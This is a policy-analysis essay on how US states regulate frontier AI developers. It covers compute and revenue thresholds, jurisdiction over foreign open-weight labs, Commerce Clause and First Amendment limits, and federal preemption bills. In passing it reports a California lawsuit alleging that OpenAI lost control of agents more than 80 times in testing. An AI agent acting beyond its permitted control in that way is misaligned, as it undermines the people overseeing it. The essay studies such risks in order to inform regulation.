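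The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each as one violation, the penalty would be roughly $200,000 for each of the two OpenAI entities being sued. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct in question. Those demands could cost the company far more than the fines. They also have force because OpenAI has offices, income and a business to protect in California, none of which the individual with $10,000 has.

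Neither of the older laws has a compute threshold. California could in principle bring similar claims against a developer that spent far less on training, if it could find the developer and had a good case. The threshold in SB 53 limits who must publish plans and report incidents, and does not change these general powers.

### Would careful companies have done it anyway?

A common objection to laws like SB 53 is that they bind only companies that were already careful. Calvin's own case partly supports this. He expected low compliance costs partly because the companies said they were already doing most of what SB 1047 required. To the extent that this was true, compliance would have cost them little because they had little to change. A company with no safety programme would have had to build one, at a higher cost.

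But the compliance condition doesn't depend on how careful a company is. A careless company with a billion dollars of sales in California has as much to lose there as a careful one, so it should comply too. The objection is stronger for developers with few assets or customers within the state's reach, but SB 53 mostly exempts them. The objection also applies to the law's content, because a careless company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak framework and following it.

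Calvin replied that even careful companies need a law to keep them careful. He described safety as a collective action problem in which each company would like to invest in safety, but competition rewards whoever releases a product first. Suppose each of two laboratories can save $15 million by skipping a safety test, and can also take $30 million of business from its rival if the rival still runs the test. Skipping adds $30 million to a laboratory's expected losses from accidents. A laboratory that skips alone comes out $15 million ahead. If both skip, neither takes business from the other, and each ends up $15 million worse off than if both had run the test. Each still does better by skipping, whatever the other does, because a laboratory that runs the test while its rival skips loses $30 million of business.

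A law changes this if breaking it costs a company more than the $15 million it gains by skipping the test. The expected fine of $5 million in the earlier example would not be enough, but with $50 million of lost business added, both laboratories would run the test and be better off than without the law. That may be one reason why OpenAI, which The Next Web says once fought California's law, asked the state in August to toughen it. A less generous explanation is that large companies can bear the costs more easily than their rivals. Calvin noticed in 2024 that technology companies that ask for regulation often want the government to require everybody else to do what they already do, and then to let them certify their own compliance.

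SB 53 offers weak protection against backsliding because companies choose the promises it enforces. A company must review its framework at least once a year, and under competitive pressure it could use the review to promise less. The law may even encourage vague promises, since precise ones are easier to break. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI tried to settle the meaning of its framework with a statement in that model's safety report. If a company can wait until it releases a model to explain what it promised, the promise won't do much to delay the release.

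Outside checks would help because they raise the chance of catching developers who break the law. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" where catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is more favourable, describing the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy by trusting companies to manage their risks while officials check what they say. But it also concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

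California has started to build such a system with two laws, signed by Newsom in September 2026, that regulate AI auditors. Unlike Illinois's law, neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an audit can reduce a company's legal liability for harm, which gives companies with a lot to lose a reason to pay for one. A developer with too few assets to be worth suing has much less reason to do so.

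The sponsors of the state laws don't seem to think the laws can restrain competition by themselves. On September 4, Wiener and the lawmakers behind New York's and Illinois's acts asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying AI was likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action". They presented the agreement as an addition to state, federal and international rules. The agreement would face the same difficulty as Calvin's threshold, because it could slow only the companies that signed it, and a developer copying their models a few months later would have no reason to join.

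## How far does a state's legal power extend?

Even a developer with a lot to lose in California has little reason to fear a state law that courts won't enforce against it. The US Constitution limits how far one state can regulate people in another, and Congress can displace state law altogether. These limits don't depend directly on what a model cost to train, but some matter more for cheap models because of who makes them and how they spread.

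### Developers in other states and countries

A state can penalise a developer outside its borders only if its statute covers the developer and a court has personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the developer.

Legislatures can write a statute's coverage broadly. According to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), Texas's AI law applies to companies that do business in Texas, make a product or service that Texas consumers use, or develop or deploy an AI system there. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating in the state, even in part. "Developed" would cover a training run in a New York data centre, and "deployed" would cover a chatbot that New Yorkers can sign up for. "Operating" may go further. If a company in Buffalo downloads the weights of a Chinese frontier model and runs them on its own servers, the model is arguably operating in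 New York, even if its developer has never dealt with anyone there.

A court may still refuse to hear the case if it lacks jurisdiction over the company. Under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, a company can face any kind of claim in its home state. Elsewhere, it must have dealings with the state that relate to the claim. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so due process doesn't prevent anyone from suing them there. Companies that sell to Californians from elsewhere can also be sued there if the claim relates to those sales. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court let Montana's courts hear a case about a crash in the state involving a car Ford had originally sold elsewhere, because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same model in Montana.

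A foreign laboratory that only publishes weights is more like the British manufacturer in *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011). The manufacturer sold metal-shearing machines through an independent American distributor, and one of them injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no power over the manufacturer, though no majority of the justices agreed on why. A laboratory that posts weights on Hugging Face similarly knows that Americans will download them, but does not target any particular state.

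California may have a better argument than New Jersey had. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed a Californian to sue a Canadian company that had allegedly put tracking software on his phone. The court held that Shopify didn't have to single out California to be sued there. But he accused Shopify of putting the software on a phone it knew was in the state, whereas somebody who downloads weights usually deals with the hosting site rather than the developer. The Civitas Institute, a think tank, argues that due process should stop one state from asserting authority over another's residents, and that courts have enforced this principle laxly.

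Even if California won its case, it would still have to collect the fine. Courts in most countries won't enforce another government's fines, and China has no treaty with the United States on recognising each other's judgments. A court in Wuhan did enforce a Los Angeles judgment in 2017, but that was a private dispute over a share transfer. A state could probably seize only the laboratory's American assets and income.

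Targeting the weights instead raises other problems. A court order normally binds the losing party and people who knowingly act with it, but it doesn't automatically bind an independent website that already holds a copy. The state would need separate grounds to act against the website, and Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally stops states from treating websites as the publishers of what their users post. It is unclear how far Section 230 protects a site that hosts weights.

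### What the pork case decided

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long held that this power also limits the states, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, stops states from favouring their own businesses over out-of-state ones, and sometimes from burdening interstate trade too heavily.

Calvin thought SB 1047 would survive such a challenge mainly because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The case concerned Proposition 12, a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small for them to turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. Their trade associations admitted that the law treated Californian and outside producers alike, but argued that it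 was still unconstitutional.

The producers first proposed an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere. The Court rejected the rule, unanimously according to *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*. The producers had relied on three older cases about milk, liquor and beer prices, but in each case the state had tried to protect its own businesses or consumers at outsiders' expense. Virtually all state laws have some effect beyond the state's borders, so the rule would have threatened many of them.

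The producers' other argument relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This divided the justices:

| Justices | Could a court weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Result they favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
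| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send it back to the lower court |

Six justices thought that a court could weigh Proposition 12's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and five thought that the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Only four held both views, so the challenge failed.

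The decision helps laws such as SB 53 because it lets a state set conditions on what companies sell within its borders, even if most of the cost falls outside the state. SB 53 applies the same threshold to every developer, and many of the companies it burdens are Californian, so it is hard to portray as protectionism. The cost of publishing a framework and reporting incidents is also small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

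A more demanding AI law would be less secure than the result of the pork case suggests. Barrett voted to dismiss because she thought the costs to farmers and the benefits of Proposition 12 were impossible to compare. But a law meant to prevent deaths and billions of dollars in damage has benefits that governments routinely express in money. If Barrett accepted that comparison and the law imposed heavy costs, five justices might be willing to weigh those costs against the benefits. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant* notes that Kavanaugh also suggested other parts of the Constitution might limit laws like Proposition 12, including the clause that makes states respect each other's laws and judgments.

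Opponents of state regulation argue that AI is different from pork. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI laws have a closer connection to interstate commerce than pork laws do. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a paper for a16z, would leave the national market to Congress and let states police harmful uses within their borders. Their distinction has some force where a state regulates training, because a company can't easily train the same model in two ways, whereas it can sell different pork in California.

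*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the other side, starts from a 1997 case in which a federal court struck down New York's restrictions on online adult material. At the time, a website couldn't tell which of its readers were in New York, so obeying the state's law meant changing the site for everyone. The essay argues that this reasoning is out of date because online services can now locate their users and adjust to each state's rules.

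That answer works well for models that run on a company's servers, because the company can switch off a feature in California alone. It works much less well for open weights. A hosting site could block downloads from California, but one person in Nevada could download a copy and pass it on. To keep a model from Californians, the state would in practice have to stop its publication everywhere. After the pork case, that wouldn't automatically make the law unconstitutional. But a judge who weighed the law's harms and benefits would have to set the loss to users in the other 49 states against a local benefit that might be small if copies were already circulating.

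### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

If a state tried to stop people from publishing model weights, they would also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Their best precedents come from disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the federal government required a licence to post strong encryption software online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that a mathematician's source code was protected expression because programmers use code to communicate ideas to each other. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected.

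Weights are harder to describe as communication than source code is. Programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for computers to run, whereas training produces weights, and people learn little from reading them. Even the *Bernstein* panel said that it wasn't treating all software as expressive. But researchers study weights and exchange modified versions of them, and the *Junger* court pointed out that musicians can communicate through a score even though most people can't read one.

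A state might win a First Amendment challenge even if model weights count as speech. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. Such a law must serve a substantial government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A ban on publishing models that had failed a particular safety test would therefore have a better chance of being upheld than a ban on all open weights.

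Whether a state law survived a constitutional challenge would also depend on how it defined a dangerous model. A count of training operations is unrelated to a model's message, but a rule based on a model's answers about pathogens would look more like regulation of content, which courts judge far more strictly. This makes cheap models hard to regulate, because a compute threshold can't pick out the few dangerous ones, and a test based on their answers would be more open to constitutional challenge.

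Files for printing guns raise a similar problem. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down plans for a plastic pistol, which people had reportedly downloaded about 100,000 times in two days. The group sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued. It reasoned that anything posted in the meantime would remain online for good, whereas the group would lose its freedom to publish only temporarily if it won. The court didn't decide whether the files were protected speech. Its reasoning would help a state seeking an emergency order against a model, as long as the state acted before the weights were public.

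A foreign laboratory may have no free-speech claim of its own, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But the American operator of a website that hosts the laboratory's model weights does have those rights, and since 1965 the Court has recognised Americans' right to receive material from abroad.

The companies that SB 53 covers can make a different free-speech argument, that the state can't force them to publish their views. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with X, formerly Twitter, against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. An AI company could argue that its opinions about catastrophic risk are just as controversial. The state would reply that it wants facts about safety procedures. The law firm Akerman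 contrasts Illinois's SB 315, which makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks, with Colorado's first AI law, which tried to influence what models say. The Illinois approach seems easier to defend.

States have also begun to restrict harmful uses directly, whatever the model cost to train. Minnesota banned AI tools that turn real pictures of people into sexual images, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the ban under the First Amendment, and the Justice Department supported the challenge (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. The judge didn't discuss whether xAI's free-speech claim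 was likely to succeed, and the company has appealed.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can override state law on most matters that involve interstate trade. The president can't do so without a statute, but President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws by other means. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Justice Department created the task force in January, but by May the Commerce Department's review of which laws were onerous had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

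The first big legal fight was over Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, raising free-speech, equal-protection and Commerce Clause claims, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026). Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the suit with an equal-protection claim.

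xAI and Colorado's attorney general then agreed to pause enforcement of the law, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on April 27, though news reports often describe this as a court blocking the law. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, xAI will file its main request for an injunction once the state has finished writing its rules, and the attorney general won't enforce the law until two weeks after a decision on that request. Meanwhile, the legislature replaced the law with a much weaker one, due to take effect in January 2027. Colorado scheduled a hearing on the new rules for October 26 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

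So the administration got much of what it wanted without a ruling on the constitutional claims. The lawsuits weren't the only reason, since Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it. Political pressure also seems to have worked in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a frontier AI law with the same compute threshold as California's SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate. Neither episode shows that a court would strike down SB 53, which has little in common with Colorado's original law.

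The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted on July 1 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law implicitly overrides a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A policy statement can explain how an agency reads a federal statute, but a court would still have to find that the statute itself conflicts with the state law.

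Congress could settle the matter but has struggled to agree. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", though they could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). A House draft in June, the Great American AI Act, combined federal safety rules with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the freeze would make it do more harm than good.

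A narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed on July 23. Its sponsors are the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the section is meant to displace, although the word "new" might seem to protect laws already in force.

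The bill's effect on cheap models is less clear. Its federal duties would apply only above 10^26 operations, but its limit on state law would protect anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size. The provisions on transparency and audits refer to "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines as risks from frontier models, so a state could probably still require the developer of a smaller model to publish a safety plan. However, the provision on incident reporting covers security incidents involving any "AI model". If a state ordered the developer of a model trained with 10^25 operations to report the theft of its weights, the bill might invalidate that order without requiring a report itself.

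States could still enforce laws that apply to businesses generally, so Bonta's case against OpenAI under public nuisance and unfair competition law would probably survive. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal act, which would carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued.

Federal power would also be limited under the bill. In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend a frontier model, along with fine-tuned copies of it and later models trained largely on its outputs. But the suspension would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and had no connection with the developer could apparently keep using them.

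On November 19, Trahan proposed to turn Section 9(b) into "floor" preemption, which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal act. By November 29, she had published a summary but no full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state law covering models below the federal threshold looks more protective almost by definition, so this version should give states more room to regulate cheap models. But courts might have to decide what counts as more protective, for example if a state required faster incident reports but weaker audits.

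The midterm elections made the stricter kind of preemption less likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will hold 30 governorships (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. The current bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it first, so she would have to introduce it again. President Trump could veto a version he dislikes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everybody voted. So neither side can easily impose its preferred rule before 2029, and the state laws will probably stay in force unless a court strikes them down or the parties compromise.

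The industry still wants a single standard. At a debate on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is stronger against state laws on models that are cheap to train than against SB 53, which exempts small companies from most of its duties.

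### Which limits depend on the cost of a model?

Federal preemption currently threatens the regulation of expensive models more than that of cheap ones, because the state laws that Congress is considering displacing apply only to expensive models. The rule against favouring local businesses and a company's right not to publish opinions against its will both apply regardless of training cost, though a small developer could invoke that right only if a state required small developers to publish opinions.

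The other limits on a state's power matter more for cheap models when the developer is far away and publishes the weights. California may have no jurisdiction over such a developer and no way to collect a fine. It also can't block the model locally without interfering with its publication everywhere else, which strengthens the objections based on interstate commerce and free speech. An expensive model can raise the same problems if its developer is abroad and publishes the weights. But a company that spends $100 million on training usually wants paying customers, and selling to Californians gives California's courts jurisdiction over it. So Calvin's assumption that a state can enforce its rules against outside companies that do business there holds up fairly well.

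A person who trains a $10,000 model in Oakland is also fully within California's jurisdiction, though the state would still have to find out about the model.

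## What should a legal threshold measure?

A threshold works only if both the developer and the state can tell who is above it, and the developer has to know before training starts. The state needs a quantity that a company can't easily hide or rearrange. That quantity should also have some relation to how dangerous the model may be and to how much the developer would lose by ignoring the state.

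SB 53 uses similar criteria. It requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to favour ones that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can check. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* includes which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it starts to carry out the law.

### What the three state laws count

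AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A specialised model of viral proteins would probably not meet this definition, however much compute went into training it. Integer operations count towards the threshold, so a developer can't avoid it by switching to integer arithmetic.

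The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training, and this difference can affect whether the law covers a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cited industry estimates that post-training took 10–20% of a model's total training compute. If post-training took 20%, a model with 8.5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training would reach a total of about 1.06 × 10^26, just over the 10^26 threshold.

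A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started training such a model and has used or intends to use that much compute. The law therefore applies from the first day of a planned run. When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish a short report of basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

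The heavier duties in SB 53 fall on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. The revenue need not come from AI or from California. Only these developers must produce the safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The lighter duties apply regardless of revenue, although *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes SB 53 as covering only developers above the revenue threshold.

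The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats these definitions almost word for word. It exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges. Its main penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties but seemingly face no fine for neglecting them. In Illinois, an engrossed version of SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same two figures and the same rule for counting operations. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the enacted definition matches California's. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that some duties, including outside audits, start a year later.

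The wording leaves some gaps. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it to an unrelated company, which trains it with 6 × 10^25 more. The finished model has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations itself. On a literal reading of California's law, the model would have no frontier developer. New York's law could treat the two companies as one developer if they had planned this together, because its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert".

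A company that buys a finished frontier model hasn't trained it. New York's original act passed the duties to anyone who acquired the full rights to the model. The amended act only requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when the model changes hands.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise questions about how to count training compute. They ask whether the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data or to repeat part of a run after a failure, and what happens if models start to learn continuously while people use them. The state laws don't expressly answer any of these questions, and regulators in different states could interpret the same words differently. This matters little to a company whose runs are far above 10^26, but a company near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the counting method that kept it exempt.

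### From training cost to revenue

SB 1047 used a $100 million training-cost threshold to exclude small companies. SB 53 uses revenue for the same purpose. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to the bill's existing compute threshold, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September, according to a later analysis by the committee, the legislature had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. It had also removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill.

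Revenue is a better threshold than training cost for a law meant to spare startups. A startup can spend $100 million of its investors' money on a training run before it has any customers, so a cost threshold doesn't reliably spare startups. Revenue also appears in a company's accounts, whereas the cost of a run must be estimated from market prices, which change quickly. And a company with $500 million in revenue is more likely to comply, because it usually has a business to protect and money to pay a fine.

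New York changed its measure mainly to match California. The original RAISE Act applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul, when she signed the act in December 2025, objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's. Under the compromise, the amended law adopted much of California's text and kept a few of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE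 Act to Align More Closely with California*.

These reasons concern fairness to small companies and consistency between states. Revenue has almost nothing to do with how dangerous a model is, and it works in these laws only because the compute threshold has already selected the models. The revenue test also applies with a delay, so a developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not be subject to the heavier duties until January 2028.

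Some bills still use training cost. SB 3444, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, defines a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in compute. At the B300's November price, a model would reach the dollar threshold first. The bill would protect developers of such models from liability for critical harms if they had published a safety protocol and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so a developer just below the threshold might want to spend more to qualify.

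### RAISE and distilled models

Unlike California's law, the act New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a provision for cheaper models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also counted any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to one of these, if the new model's final training run cost more than $5 million. At the B300's November price, $5 million buys about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1/44 of the usual 10^26 threshold.

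The bill's duties fell only on "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company with one frontier model that wasn't distilled met that condition automatically, since such a model had to cost more than $100 million to qualify. The condition mattered only for a company whose frontier models were all distilled. The AI Alliance, which campaigned against the bill, overstated its reach by telling readers that it bound any developer who spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or a distilled one.

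The clause would therefore have applied mostly to the smaller models that leading companies distil from their own large ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, which could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If OpenAI had distilled a similar model for more than $5 million, the original RAISE Act would have covered it, but SB 53 would not.

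A company like DeepSeek would have been harder to cover. A run like V4-Pro's costs about $21 million, so the company would have had to train roughly five such models, each distilled from another company's frontier model, before it had any obligations under New York's law.

New York would also have had to prove the distillation. The act defined it as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. A developer might have avoided the definition by using the stronger model to grade the new model's attempts during reinforcement learning, or by distilling a model that was itself distilled. Moonshot could have argued that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, wasn't smaller than Claude, whose size Anthropic doesn't publish. Even an honest developer would have had trouble applying the rule before training,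 because it couldn't know how much compute another company had used to train a closed model, or how close its own model would come to that model's capabilities.

The amending act repealed the whole article that contained the clause, and the replacement has neither the distillation rule nor the $100 million cost threshold, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. CSIS thinks legislators had probably added the clause because of DeepSeek-R1, a low-cost model from January 2025. It suggests they removed it when they realised that a rule about one technique would miss cheap, powerful models made in other ways. That is a good argument against the clause, but Hochul wanted California's text, which is enough to explain the removal.

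Under the present laws, the developer of a distilled model counts the operations it used on the new model but not those that trained the teacher. The Center for Data Innovation complains that companies can derive cheap models from expensive ones in several ways, including distillation, quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) and pruning (deleting some of them). But the laws probably treat quantisation and pruning differently from distillation. A quantised or pruned copy is a modification of an existing model, so the original training run still counts towards the total, and a frontier model should still qualify as one after compression.

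### Regulating companies instead of models

Compute appealed to regulators partly because pre-training at scale made the industry easy to monitor. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that a company scaling up needed large amounts of scarce chips and energy, which governments could track, and that scaling laws roughly predicted how much its models would improve. OpenAI's o1 weakened both advantages because its gains came largely from reinforcement learning and from letting the model think for longer before it answered.

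Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a law for frontier AI should apply to large developers, with a threshold that ignores the properties of individual models. They compare AI to banking. American law often regulates a bank as a whole because its products change quickly and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Product-by-product approval makes sense for drugs because they take years to develop, and a later change in the manufacturer's procedures doesn't make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory.

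They also describe risks that no measurement of a model would detect. A company might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. It might hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing such failures. Two models can be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a capable autonomous agent and the other, much weaker, was trained on unpublished data about biological weapons. Dozens of small models working together may also be able to do what a single large one could, even if each is far below a compute threshold.

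Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an illustrative law covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A developer would know from its budget whether the law applied, and no one would have to count operations. They expect this threshold to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. But the companies' spending changes quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

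SB 53 already regulates part of how a company runs itself. The frameworks it requires must cover internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. But a framework has to apply only to the company's frontier models. If OpenAI trains a small model with 3 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 doesn't require a framework or a safety report for it, however large OpenAI is. A law with a threshold based on the company could cover that model without a clause about distillation.

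One objection to regulating companies is that a dangerous laboratory may have little revenue. This objection applies to a threshold based on revenue but not to one based on spending, because a laboratory can't train large models without spending money on them.

Foreign developers are a more serious difficulty for a spending threshold. If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can see how many parameters it has, and if they also know how much text it was trained on, they can estimate the compute. They can't work out the company's whole research budget from this information. A spending threshold would therefore be harder than a compute threshold to apply to foreign companies, which have the least reason to open their accounts to an American state.

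A company might also divide itself up. The sample law refers to an "individual or entity" and doesn't add affiliates together, so two subsidiaries of one parent could spend $600 million each and both stay exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that regulators may sometimes have to treat closely related companies as a group. The affiliate rule in SB 53 is an example of how to do this, but it covers only companies linked by control. If researchers leave a large laboratory with a licence to its methods and start an independent company, the laboratory's revenue and spending don't count towards the new company's.

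Large technology companies would have some freedom in their accounting, too. The sample law counts spending whose "express or foreseeable aim" is a model that reasons about as well as people do or better. Google or Amazon would have to separate that spending from research on advertising, robots and speech recognition, which the same staff often do on the same chips. This freedom matters little for companies that spend tens of billions, but a company spending $1.1 billion would have a reason to reclassify some of its projects.

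### Measuring the danger itself

The most natural measure is what a model can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing body, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and revise it regularly. The European Union's AI Act considers both training compute and capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but a developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The EU's AI Office can also designate models below that threshold.

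Capability is a poor test of whether a law applies, because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that such a law would give developers a reason not to look for them. If a failed safety test brought a company under regulation, the easiest way to avoid regulation would be to run fewer tests. A government laboratory could remove that incentive by testing models, but it would need access before release, and a developer not yet under the law wouldn't have to grant it.

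SB 53 uses compute and revenue to determine which developers must assess their models for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These large frontier developers must explain in their frameworks how they make that assessment and what they do about any such capabilities, so the safeguards depend on the results. This use of compute is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended. Its weakness is that a developer below the compute threshold never has to assess its models.

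| Measure | Known before training? | Hard to evade? | Tied to danger? | Tied to the state's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Fairly, except through distillation or split runs | Well for new abilities, poorly for copies | Roughly |
| Cost of a training run | Roughly, since prices move | About the same as compute | Less than compute | Roughly |
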